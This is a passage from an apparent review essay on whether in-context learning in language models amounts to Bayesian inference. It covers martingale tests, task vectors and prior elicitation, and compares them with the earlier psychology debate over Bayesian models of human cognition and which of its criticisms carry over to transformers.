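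The first row had to be zero, since a network without access to position can't respond to it. The other rows undermine the explanation that positional encodings cause large order effects, because networks that had these encodings but were trained only on exchangeable data learned to ignore order almost completely. In GPT-4o mini, reordering 20 tosses produced a variance of 0.0102, about 3,000 times the largest value in the table. The large effects in language models more plausibly come from training on ordinary text, where order matters. An earlier version of the paper claims that transformers with positional information "necessarily" violate exchangeability, which is true only if tiny violations count.

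The revised version accepts that the martingale tests refute exact Bayesian prediction and argues that the violations should be measured in log loss. Suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.6, and a model forecasts 0.5 when the tosses come in one order and 0.7 in another. Relative to the Bayesian forecast, the model's excess expected log loss is 0.029 bits in the first order and 0.033 bits in the second, while the average of its two forecasts has no excess loss. Chlon and colleagues prove that, in general, the average excess loss over orders equals the excess loss of the order-averaged forecast plus a nonnegative loss from using a single order.

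Any forecaster's predictions stop depending on order once they are averaged over all orders. A forecaster who looks only at the last flip, and gives heads a probability of 0.9 after a head and 0.3 after a tail, has an average forecast of 0.69 over all orders of 13 heads and 7 tails. That looks reasonable, but the average would be the same after 1,300 heads and 700 tails. Calling a model "Bayesian in expectation" is therefore informative only if its averaged forecast is close to a Bayesian one. Even then, people who use a model normally give it one order, so they don't see the average.

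The same approach also gives a lower limit on the gap to Bayes that holds for every prior that treats the examples as exchangeable, which natural text otherwise lacks. With two possible outcomes, the gap in bits is at least 2.9 times the squared difference between the model's forecast and the Bayesian one, by Pinsker's inequality. An exchangeable predictor gives the same forecast for every order of the examples, and the average squared distance of the model's forecasts from any single number is at least their variance. So the average gap is at least 2.9 times the variance across orders. (Chlon and colleagues prove a looser version.) For GPT-4o mini, the gap is at least 0.029 bits after 20 tosses and 0.007 after 200. In two sets of simple classification tasks with eight examples each, the variances were 0.0178 and 0.0370, so the average gap was at least 0.05 and 0.11 bits.

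Chlon and colleagues also measured the models' gaps from an exact Bayesian directly, after mixing 1% of a uniform forecast into each model's own. After 256 tosses, the gap was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. They present these gaps as small, but an exact Bayesian at that point loses only about 0.003 bits per toss by not knowing the coin's bias. Adding the 0.020-bit gap brings Qwen2.5-7B's loss to about that of a Bayesian who has seen 30 tosses, so it used its evidence poorly. On a regression task with one input, its gap was larger, at 0.131 bits after 100 examples.

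To show that the forecasts are specifically Bayesian, they compare Qwen with rival predictors. One rival forecasts the observed frequencies. Qwen came closer to the Bayesian predictor, mostly in short prompts, where this rival often gives zero probability to symbols that haven't appeared yet. Another rival adds one to each count before computing frequencies. They class this method as frequentist, although it is exactly the posterior predictive for a uniform prior. The comparison shows that Qwen reserves some probability for unseen symbols, as almost any sensible forecaster would.

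### Reading a list as ordered text

A defender could also deny that the model should treat the examples as exchangeable. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) treats exchangeable sequences as a special case of a wider family in which the next item may depend directly on the ones just before it, so a predictor could be Bayesian and still fail the martingale test. For example, if a source repeats the last toss with probability 0.9, someone certain of this who has just seen a head gives the next toss a 0.9 probability of heads, but the toss after that a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

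The defence is somewhat plausible for weak patterns. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would give about 37 bits of evidence against a source that repeats with probability 0.9, but only about 0.4 bits against one that repeats with probability 0.45. A Bayesian who had learned from the internet might reasonably still consider the second source, since people who invent coin tosses avoid long runs and the internet contains many invented sequences. But the prompts in the 2024 tests stated that the tosses were independent, and a tendency to repeat or alternate wouldn't explain a steady drift toward 1. Like other wider priors proposed after the fact, this defence should be treated with caution, because some source with memory can fit nearly any pattern of drift.

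This test applies less directly to the 2021 theory than to the simplified claim based on it, because the theory assumes a training source that isn't exchangeable. Falck and colleagues add, however, that the theorem's assumptions make its predictor behave much like one that treats the examples as exchangeable. Researchers who rely on the Bayesian interpretation in practice have begun to enforce Bayesian behaviour. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) states that its method assumes such behaviour, and the method encourages order-independent generation and filters out samples that violate the assumption.

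### Drift in answers to ordinary questions

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions, a more natural use of a language model than predicting coin tosses. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, repeatedly in one sequence, and recorded its probabilities for the options after each answer. Averaged over many sequences, the probabilities shifted markedly over the first five or so answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt beforehand removed most of this early drift. Fine-tuning with a penalty on drift also reduced it, without loss of accuracy.

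Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it. Even a perfect result would be ambiguous, because copying could also produce it. Suppose a model chooses each answer by copying one at random from the answers so far plus one imaginary A and one imaginary B. Its forecasts equal the posterior predictive for a uniform prior over the share of A answers, so it would pass every martingale test. The latent variable in such a test is the model's own long-run share of each answer, which need not correspond to any task.

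*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the test to reasoning. It measures a model's belief before and after the model reasons step by step or debates a copy of itself, then checks whether the first belief predicts the direction of the change. If beliefs above one half tend to rise and those below tend to fall, the score counts this as entrenchment. A bad score implies bad updating only under an extra assumption, because the evidence here isn't sampled from the model's own forecasts. For example, if a Bayesian with the two-coin prior only ever sees the 2/3 coin, his belief will rise on average because his prior was wrong about the world. Falck and colleagues avoid this problem by using the model's own samples.

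Two models can also make the same forecast but differ in how readily they would change it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates the content of a belief from the weight of evidence behind it, in models including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. The distinction matters for the Bayesian account because a posterior determines both. The martingale tests above used much older models, whose failures may not carry over to newer ones. The review in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) still lists violations of exchangeability, weighting of examples by position and incoherent probability judgements among the known departures from Bayes' rule.

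### Task-like variables inside the models

A language model could fail these tests and still represent something like a latent task. Researchers have looked for one in embeddings, the lists of activations that summarise the text so far. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, who had applied de Finetti's theorem to topics, recovered a document's mix of topics from language-model embeddings. The topics came from a statistical topic model in which the analyst chooses the number of topics. The result therefore shows that embeddings contain this information at the level of detail the analyst chose, but not that the language model divides text the same way.

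Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, asked what an embedding must contain for forecasts to be optimal, and tested their answer on three-layer transformers trained on synthetic data. In the experiment closest to inferring a task, each sequence consisted of points from one of 784 possible rectangles. They used a simple probe to estimate the posterior probability of every rectangle from a 128-number embedding. With rectangles on an evenly spaced grid, the probe identified the right one 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. On an uneven grid, it did so 66% and 88.5% of the time.

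These networks come closer than most to the inference that the 2021 account describes, in which the evidence gradually identifies one hidden task. But the posterior over rectangles depends only on the number of points and the outermost coordinates in each of the four directions. A network could therefore give the probe everything it needs by tracking those five numbers, without computing 784 probabilities. In a further check, the tenth token could be recovered perfectly from the embedding after it, but the previous nine only roughly, which suggests that the networks summarise the sequence rather than store it whole.

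Work on task vectors gives more direct evidence for language models. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the activations a model produced at the end of a prompt of examples and inserted them into a run on a new input with no examples. The model then often performed the demonstrated task. Unlike a probe, this intervention shows that the model uses the information in the activations. But the result fits the retrieval account at least as well as the Bayesian one, because a single vector might represent one chosen task without any record of the alternatives, whereas a posterior would have to include their probabilities. Prompts that leave two tasks equally probable could separate the accounts. The Bayesian account would be favored if inserting vectors from these prompts produced predictions between those of the two tasks, and further examples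 then shifted the predictions at the rate Bayes' rule implies.

### Priors read from a model's own answers

It may be possible to infer a language model's prior from its answers, even if nobody can write that prior down. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used a method that psychologists use on people. They showed GPT-4 some data, asked for an estimate, generated new data from that estimate and asked again, in 100 separate chains. The questions covered the strength of causes, proportions and everyday quantities. If the model samples each estimate from its posterior, the estimates eventually follow its prior.

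An example with two coins shows why. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, and the prior gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each round, we toss the last estimated coin once and sample a new estimate from the posterior given that toss. After a head, the posterior probability of the 2/3 coin is 8/9, and after a tail it is 2/3. If the last estimate was the 2/3 coin, the next one is the same with probability 2/3 × 8/9 + 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.815. If it was the 1/3 coin, the next is the 2/3 coin with probability 1/3 × 8/9 + 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.741. In the long run, the 2/3 coin makes up exactly 0.8 of the estimates, which matches its prior probability.

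The method fails if the answerer always names the more probable coin. The 2/3 coin is more probable even after a tail, so he names it every time, and the chain wrongly suggests a prior of 1. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines the proportion task in light of this difference between sampling and always giving the best answer. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their approach assumes in-context learning is Bayesian, so the priors it yields can't be evidence that it is. But the assumption is testable. For a Bayesian who samples, the chain gives the same prior whether each round supplies one toss or ten, so a result that changed with the number of tosses would refute the assumption.

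Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, tested whether a language model updates by Bayes' rule. They instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to predict like a linear model on medical datasets and one synthetic dataset. For each description of the task, they asked for predictions on 25 random inputs and fitted a linear model to them, which gave one draw of the weights GPT-3.5-turbo was implicitly using. Doing this without data in the prompt gave an estimated prior, and doing it with real examples gave an estimated posterior. They then applied Bayes' rule numerically to the estimated prior and compared the result with the estimated posterior.

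This provides a reference predictor without requiring knowledge of the training text. The results counted against the Bayesian account. After seeing examples, GPT-3.5-turbo made reliably linear predictions on only two of the five datasets. The two posteriors agreed well on one of these, about diabetes progression, but differed on the other, about heart disease.

Capstick and colleagues also asked the model directly for a prior, as one might ask an expert for a best guess and a margin of error. The stated priors differed from those implied by the model's predictions. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (the maximum), the distance between them ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary infections. The implied priors often centred near zero, as they would if they held little information about which measurements matter, while the stated priors led to more accurate predictions.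 "The model's prior" is therefore ambiguous here, since it depends on how the researcher obtains it.

The extraction procedure recovers the spread of the prior only if all 25 predictions in a batch come from one draw of the weights. If the model used a fresh draw for each input, the fitted line would average over the draws and the estimated prior would be too narrow. The test could then wrongly suggest that the model violates Bayes' rule. Running the same procedure on predictions from a simulated Bayesian would show how large this error is.

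## The earlier dispute over Bayesian models of human cognition

Psychologists debated Bayesian explanations of human thought about ten years before the 2021 account of in-context learning. Many had reported that people's perceptions, memories and judgements came close to those of an ideal Bayesian. Critics replied that a modeller who is free to choose the prior can make almost any behaviour look ideal.

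### A contested model of everyday predictions

In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict totals from partial information. One question was how long a poem is if a friend's favourite line is, say, line 12. Others were about life spans, terms in the US House of Representatives and film takings.

Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, describe the model behind the poem question. The hypotheses are the possible lengths of the poem, and the prior is the distribution of lengths in an online collection. In the likelihood, every line is equally likely to be the favourite, so line 12 of a 24-line poem has a probability of 1/24. The forecast is the median of the posterior.

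Suppose that 20% of poems have 12 lines, 40% have 24 and 40% have 48. If the friend quotes line 12, the posterior probabilities of these lengths are proportional to 0.2/12, 0.4/24 and 0.4/48, which gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The posterior median is 24 lines, so the model predicts 12 more.

According to Marcus and Davis, Bayesian forecasts matched people's answers very accurately on seven of the nine questions. Griffiths and Tenenbaum called the answers about poems "indistinguishable from optimal Bayesian predictions".

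Part of the agreement between the model's forecasts and people's answers came from plotting total lengths, which can't be smaller than the number of the quoted line. If a friend quotes line 67 of a poem, a model forecast of 75 lines and a human answer of 80 look close, but they imply 8 and 13 remaining lines. When Marcus and Davis plotted the remaining lines instead, the model still had some predictive value but no longer matched the answers closely.

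The likelihood is a more serious problem. An online list of readers' favourite passages shows that they are usually the first or last line of a poem, with last lines about twice as common. Suppose the last line is the favourite 60% of the time and the first line 30%, while the other lines share the remaining 10%. Line 12 is then the favourite with probability 0.6 in a 12-line poem, but only 0.1/22 in a 24-line poem and 0.1/46 in a 48-line one. The posterior probability of 12 lines rises from 0.4 to 0.98, and the model predicts no more lines.

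The film question has the same weakness. The model assumes that a person is equally likely to hear about any amount up to the film's final total, but films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so people were unlikely to hear a total as low as $10 million. Under a more realistic assumption, the model's forecasts would be lower and people's answers would be overestimates.

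This criticism undermines the claim that people are optimal, but not the claim that they are Bayesian. In a supplement to the article, Marcus and Davis stress that their alternatives are probabilistic models with the same structure. People might apply Bayes' rule while being wrong about how friends choose lines. To test that, researchers would need independent evidence of what people assume, which the 2006 study didn't collect. Even the true likelihood is debatable, since a friend who read out a last line would probably call it the last line rather than line 12.

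### The charges

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected to explaining behaviour from rational principles alone, without psychological or neural processes. They compared this programme to behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. They considered Bayesian inference itself "conceptually trivial" and thought that a model's strong assumptions often lie in its set of hypotheses and in the algorithm that approximates the inference. They also argued that modellers seldom check their assumptions about the environment against measurements, and that many Bayesian models restate existing theories of mechanism. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a commentary on the article, described a wider tendency to call human judgements rational once the data are known.

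Critics of the identity claim also call the Bayesian account trivial, but Jones and Love have a different concern. They worry that people credit Bayes' rule for a model's success and so overlook the model's substantive assumptions.

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, documented cases in which modellers chose such assumptions to fit the data. (This is Colin Davis; Marcus's co-author is Ernest Davis.) In one case, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) used a prior that favours slow speeds to explain why objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast, as in fog. Suppose the prior over speeds is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and an object moves at speed 4. In clear conditions, with a measurement noise variance of 1, the posterior mean is 4 × 4/(4 + 1) = 3.2. In fog the noise variance might be 4, and the posterior mean falls to 4 × 4/(4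 + 4) = 2.

Weiss and his co-authors acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior. Later experiments found that people often overestimate the speed of fast objects at low contrast, which a prior of this shape can't explain. Stocker and Simoncelli replied in 2006 that their version of the model could fit such results with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Bowers and Davis object that Stocker and Simoncelli gave no reason for the new prior apart from the data.

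Modellers can adjust the goal as well as the prior. Goalkeepers facing a penalty usually dive before the kick, although they would save more shots if they waited. In 2009, Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie argued that diving is optimal for a goalkeeper who also cares how he will feel after a goal, since conceding one while standing still feels worse. Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers had waited, they would also have been optimal under the same analysis, with the simpler goal of saving shots.

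Oaksford and Chater's Bayesian theory of reasoning makes opposite assumptions about how common events are in two kinds of task. In the Wason card task, people see cards marked A, K, 2 and 7 and must test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Logic requires turning over the A and the 7, but most people turn over the A and often the 2. Oaksford and Chater showed that A and 2 are the most informative choices if both symbols are rare in the world. But when people judge whether a conclusion follows from a conditional rule, the same model fits the results of 65 experiments only if the corresponding events are common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat the rule as a conjecture in the card task and as an assertion when judging conclusions. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

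Bowers and Davis also complained that Bayesian modellers rarely compare their models with non-Bayesian rivals. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei fit the answers from the 2006 study as well as the Bayesian model did, using a rule that drew on only two memories for each prediction. They proposed the rule to show that the data didn't require detailed, accurate priors, not as a realistic theory. Bowers and Davis suggest that people predicting life spans may simply know that life expectancy is about 75 and add a few years for anyone older.

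Marcus and Davis also accused modellers of selecting tasks on which their models do well. In one study, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum asked people whether towers of blocks would fall. A model that combined correct Newtonian physics with some perceptual noise closely predicted their answers. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which involve the same principles. It predicted that people would always answer correctly, but children and many adults make systematic errors, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot.

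They also showed how much a fit can depend on the assumed decision rule. In a 2012 study by Frank and Goodman, people bet on which of three objects a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers choose a word with probability inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits. For the blue circle, "circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so speakers say "blue" a third of the time. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so speakers say "blue" half the time. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

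Under the usual rule of decision theory, speakers would always choose the most specific word. They would never call the circle "blue", so a listener who hears "blue" should be certain that they mean the square. Frank and Goodman's rule fitted the bets almost perfectly. The usual rule fitted much worse, although Marcus and Davis think it is better justified a priori.

### The replies

Leading Bayesian modellers denied holding the views that the critics attacked. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied to Jones and Love that Bayesian cognitive science does study algorithms and compare models rigorously.

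Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, answered Bowers and Davis by distinguishing models from frameworks. Data can refute a particular Bayesian model, but the Bayesian framework is a set of tools for building models and, like the germ theory of disease, is judged by how productive it is. They argue that other frameworks are just as flexible. Neural network modellers also choose architectures, learning rules and training sets, but Bayesian modellers have to state their assumptions openly as priors and likelihoods. They also point out that Griffiths and Tenenbaum derived the priors in the 2006 study from empirical data. This is a good defence for most of the study's questions, but not for the disputed likelihoods. Marcus and Davis also report that Griffiths and Tenenbaum tuned one distribution, for a question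 about waiting times, to people's answers.

Griffiths and colleagues also deny that people must be computing the optimum if their behaviour matches it. They compare a Bayesian model to the aerodynamics of bird flight, which explains why wings have to work in a certain way but leaves the muscles and bones to biologists. The two accounts of flight aren't rivals, so it may make no sense to reject whichever fits less well. Griffiths et al. (2010) had called the Bayesian approach "function-first" and contrasted it with the "mechanism-first" strategy of many neural-network modellers. The 2012 reply treats the two kinds of model as complementary, because a neural network might show how the brain solves a problem while a Bayesian model shows why the solution makes sense.

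In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that many articles do claim optimality, sometimes in their titles. They also questioned what remains of the Bayesian approach if its claims are only about function. In their view, any reasonably adaptive system learns from past experience, so Bayesian and non-Bayesian models will make similar predictions, and a different set of priors might fit the data as well as the published one. They suspected that these more modest claims would have caused much less excitement.

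The distinction between models and frameworks is sound, but it weakens the claim that human cognition is Bayesian. If no experiment can refute the framework, then that claim isn't an experimental finding, and modellers have to defend each model separately. The same applies to the claim that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference.

Goodman, Frank and colleagues replied to Marcus and Davis in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). The six co-authors include several of the modellers whose studies Marcus and Davis had criticised. One of the six also discussed the danger of overfitting in a blog post, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014). Griffiths and colleagues had already defended the proportional decision rule in 2012. They cite a long tradition of models in which people choose options in proportion to their probabilities, so the rule wasn't devised for one experiment.

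Tauber and colleagues proposed in 2017 that psychologists drop the claim of optimality and keep Bayesian models as descriptions of behaviour. On the poem question, researchers would use people's answers to infer what people assume about favourite lines, whether or not the assumption is true. The proposal removes the dispute about which likelihood is correct, but it makes the flexibility of priors more important. A prior inferred from one set of answers is informative only if it predicts another set.

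### Limited computation

Resource-rational analysis keeps the idea of an optimum but holds that people use whichever procedure gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort of computing. Griffiths and colleagues describe one example, a proposal by Vul and co-workers that people decide by drawing a single sample from the posterior.

Suppose the posterior gives one option a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. A person who always chooses the first option is right 80% of the time. A person who draws one sample chooses the first option with probability 0.8, and is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Drawing three samples and following the majority raises this only to 0.74. If a correct answer earns one point and each sample subtracts 0.05 points, one sample gives a net 0.63 and three give 0.59. If each sample subtracts only 0.01 points, three are better. In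 the 2006 study, the spread of people's predictions resembled the posterior distribution, as it would if each person answered with a sample.

A modeller could also adjust the cost of a sample after seeing the data. So the theory is testable only if researchers can measure that cost independently, or change it and predict the effect, for instance by raising the reward for a correct answer.

A procedure that approximates Bayesian inference may also look nothing like Bayes' rule. Shi and co-workers showed that a person can approximate some Bayesian models by storing past examples and weighting them by their similarity to the present case. The stored examples act as samples from the prior and the similarity acts as the likelihood, but the procedure computes neither. Attention in a transformer also weights earlier items by a kind of similarity, so a network could approximate a posterior predictive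 distribution in much the same way.

### The explicit-Bayes hypothesis

Xue and Rahnev argue in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026) that the debate stalled because the two sides often meant different things by "Bayesian". They say that the computational-level claim is a framework for explaining why cognition is as it is. Alongside it, they propose testing the narrower claim that the mind's algorithms explicitly apply Bayes' rule, which can be true even if the priors are wrong. For a given task, this hypothesis gains support if the best-fitting model in a chosen set applies Bayes' rule, and loses support if it doesn't.

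Some tasks can't separate the possibilities. Suppose a flashed image belongs to category A or B, and the viewer's internal evidence x is normally distributed around 1 for A and −1 for B, with variance σ². The natural logarithm of the posterior odds for A is

2x/σ² + ln(prior odds)

If A and B are equally common, Bayes' rule chooses A whenever x is above 0, however much noise there is. A viewer who compares x with a fixed threshold of 0 makes the same choices without using any probabilities. If A is three times as common as B, the Bayesian threshold moves to −0.55 when σ² = 1 and to −2.2 when σ² = 4. A viewer who shifts the threshold by the same amount at both noise levels will choose differently from a Bayesian.

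Xue and Rahnev therefore recommend simple tasks with many conditions. Their example combines four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, giving 64 conditions. They consider confidence ratings especially promising because people who give them are often reporting probabilities. In the example with even prior odds, evidence of x = 1 justifies a confidence of 0.88 when σ² = 1 but only 0.62 when σ² = 4. Someone who judged confidence by the strength of the evidence alone would report the same value both times. Xue and Rahnev cite several studies, including their own, in which models based on evidence strength alone fit better, but they call the findings preliminary.

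The test depends on which models researchers include, because a better non-Bayesian model could always turn up later. But it defines what would count against a Bayesian claim, which claims about the mechanism in transformers often fail to do. Many transformers that match the posterior predictive would probably fail by Xue and Rahnev's definition. They don't count some models as explicit-Bayes if those models rely on amortized inference, in which a system learns to produce the answer directly instead of calculating it from a prior and a likelihood each time. Training a transformer on sequences from a known prior is a form of amortized inference, so the resulting network could be Bayesian at the computational level without being explicit-Bayes.

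### Which charges apply to transformers

Researchers who train small transformers have advantages that psychologists lack, but those who study large language models lose some of them again.

| Charge | People | Small transformers trained from scratch | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is guesswork | Modellers infer the goal from behaviour | Researchers set the training loss | The goal is log loss in pretraining but less clear after post-training |
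| The prior is adjustable | Modellers sometimes measure it | Researchers set the training prior | Nobody can state it |
| The likelihood is adjustable | Modellers often assume it | Researchers specify how each sequence arises | Nobody knows how the model takes a prompt to have arisen |
| Mechanism is out of view | Direct evidence is hard to get | Researchers can inspect and change activations | They can do so when the weights are public |
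| Rival models are missing | Modellers often leave them out | It depends on the study | It depends on the study |
| The tasks are selective | Critics list failures beside the successes | Researchers choose mostly simple tasks | Researchers choose the prompts |

The objection that researchers are guessing the goal hardly applies to small transformers. Psychologists who say that people behave optimally have to argue that evolution or experience pushed people toward the optimum. With a small transformer, training demonstrably lowers a known loss, and we know from the identity claim which predictor minimizes that loss. So a functional explanation is better supported for a small transformer than for a person, at least on prompts like the training data.

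Being able to set the prior is almost as useful. The disputes over slow speeds and rare cards arose because the modellers needed a particular prior to fit the behaviour. Feder and Urbanke instead fixed a prior before training and checked whether the network reproduced the resulting forecasts. But setting the prior doesn't guarantee that the network follows it, as Raventós and colleagues found above their task diversity threshold. Psychologists would recognise the choice between calling such a network optimal under one prior and suboptimal under another, but here the memorizing and generalizing priors both came from the design of the experiment.

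Jones and Love complained that Bayesian models of human cognition ignored mechanism. Researchers studying in-context learning can't excuse this by saying that mechanisms are hard to observe, because they can replace the activations that seem to encode a posterior and see whether the forecast changes. Many of their studies still compare only forecasts, so the complaint applies to those studies.

Access to a network doesn't answer the objections that researchers neglect rival models and select favourable cases. Arora and colleagues tested their formula against rivals, but Bigelow and colleagues didn't. Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states only in processes that the models predict well, so their study doesn't show how often the models form them in less favourable cases. Marcus and Davis recommended studying one domain in depth, including the tasks on which a model fails. The experiments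 with coins outside the training mixture come close to doing so.

The objection about adjustable priors applies fully to Bayesian accounts of large language models. In Bayesian readings of the random-label experiment by Min and colleagues, the assumed reliability of labels plays the same role as the assumption about favourite lines. Both are assumptions about how the evidence was produced, and changing either can completely change the forecast. In 2021, Xie and colleagues had to make such assumptions explicit when they described how a prompt joins examples together, and their theorem depends on them.

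Researchers can search the training text of some language models, whereas psychologists have no full record of what a person has read. Counting the wrong labels in the training text would be like checking where favourite lines actually fall.

Of the researchers discussed here, Griffiths connects the two debates most directly. He co-wrote the 2006 study and several of the replies to critics, then applied Bayesian ideas to language models. In 2024, he and Zhu estimated GPT-4's priors by feeding its answers back to it as new data. The method uses a principle that Griffiths and Kalish derived for people in 2007, that information passed between Bayesian learners changes to match their shared prior. In 2009, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish used it to estimate people's priors about everyday quantities, which partly answered the demand for independent evidence. They also found that the Bayesian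 model predicted new data better than the two-memory rule, though Bowers and Davis dismissed that rule as a straw man.

Wurgaft and colleagues used rational analysis, the approach from psychology that Jones and Love had criticized, to explain how training selects a strategy. In *Is human compositionality meta-learned?*, Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) suggest that people's ability to combine familiar parts in new ways comes from an in-context learning algorithm that they learn during development. The paper cites Xie and colleagues on in-context learning in language models but doesn't discuss whether that learning is Bayesian.

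Transformers could also help settle the psychologists' dispute about methods. Researchers could train networks on a known prior, apply the feedback method that Griffiths used on people and GPT-4, and see whether the method recovers that prior. They could test Xue and Rahnev's method by comparing models of a network's confidence ratings, then examining its activations to see whether the winning model describes the network's actual computation.
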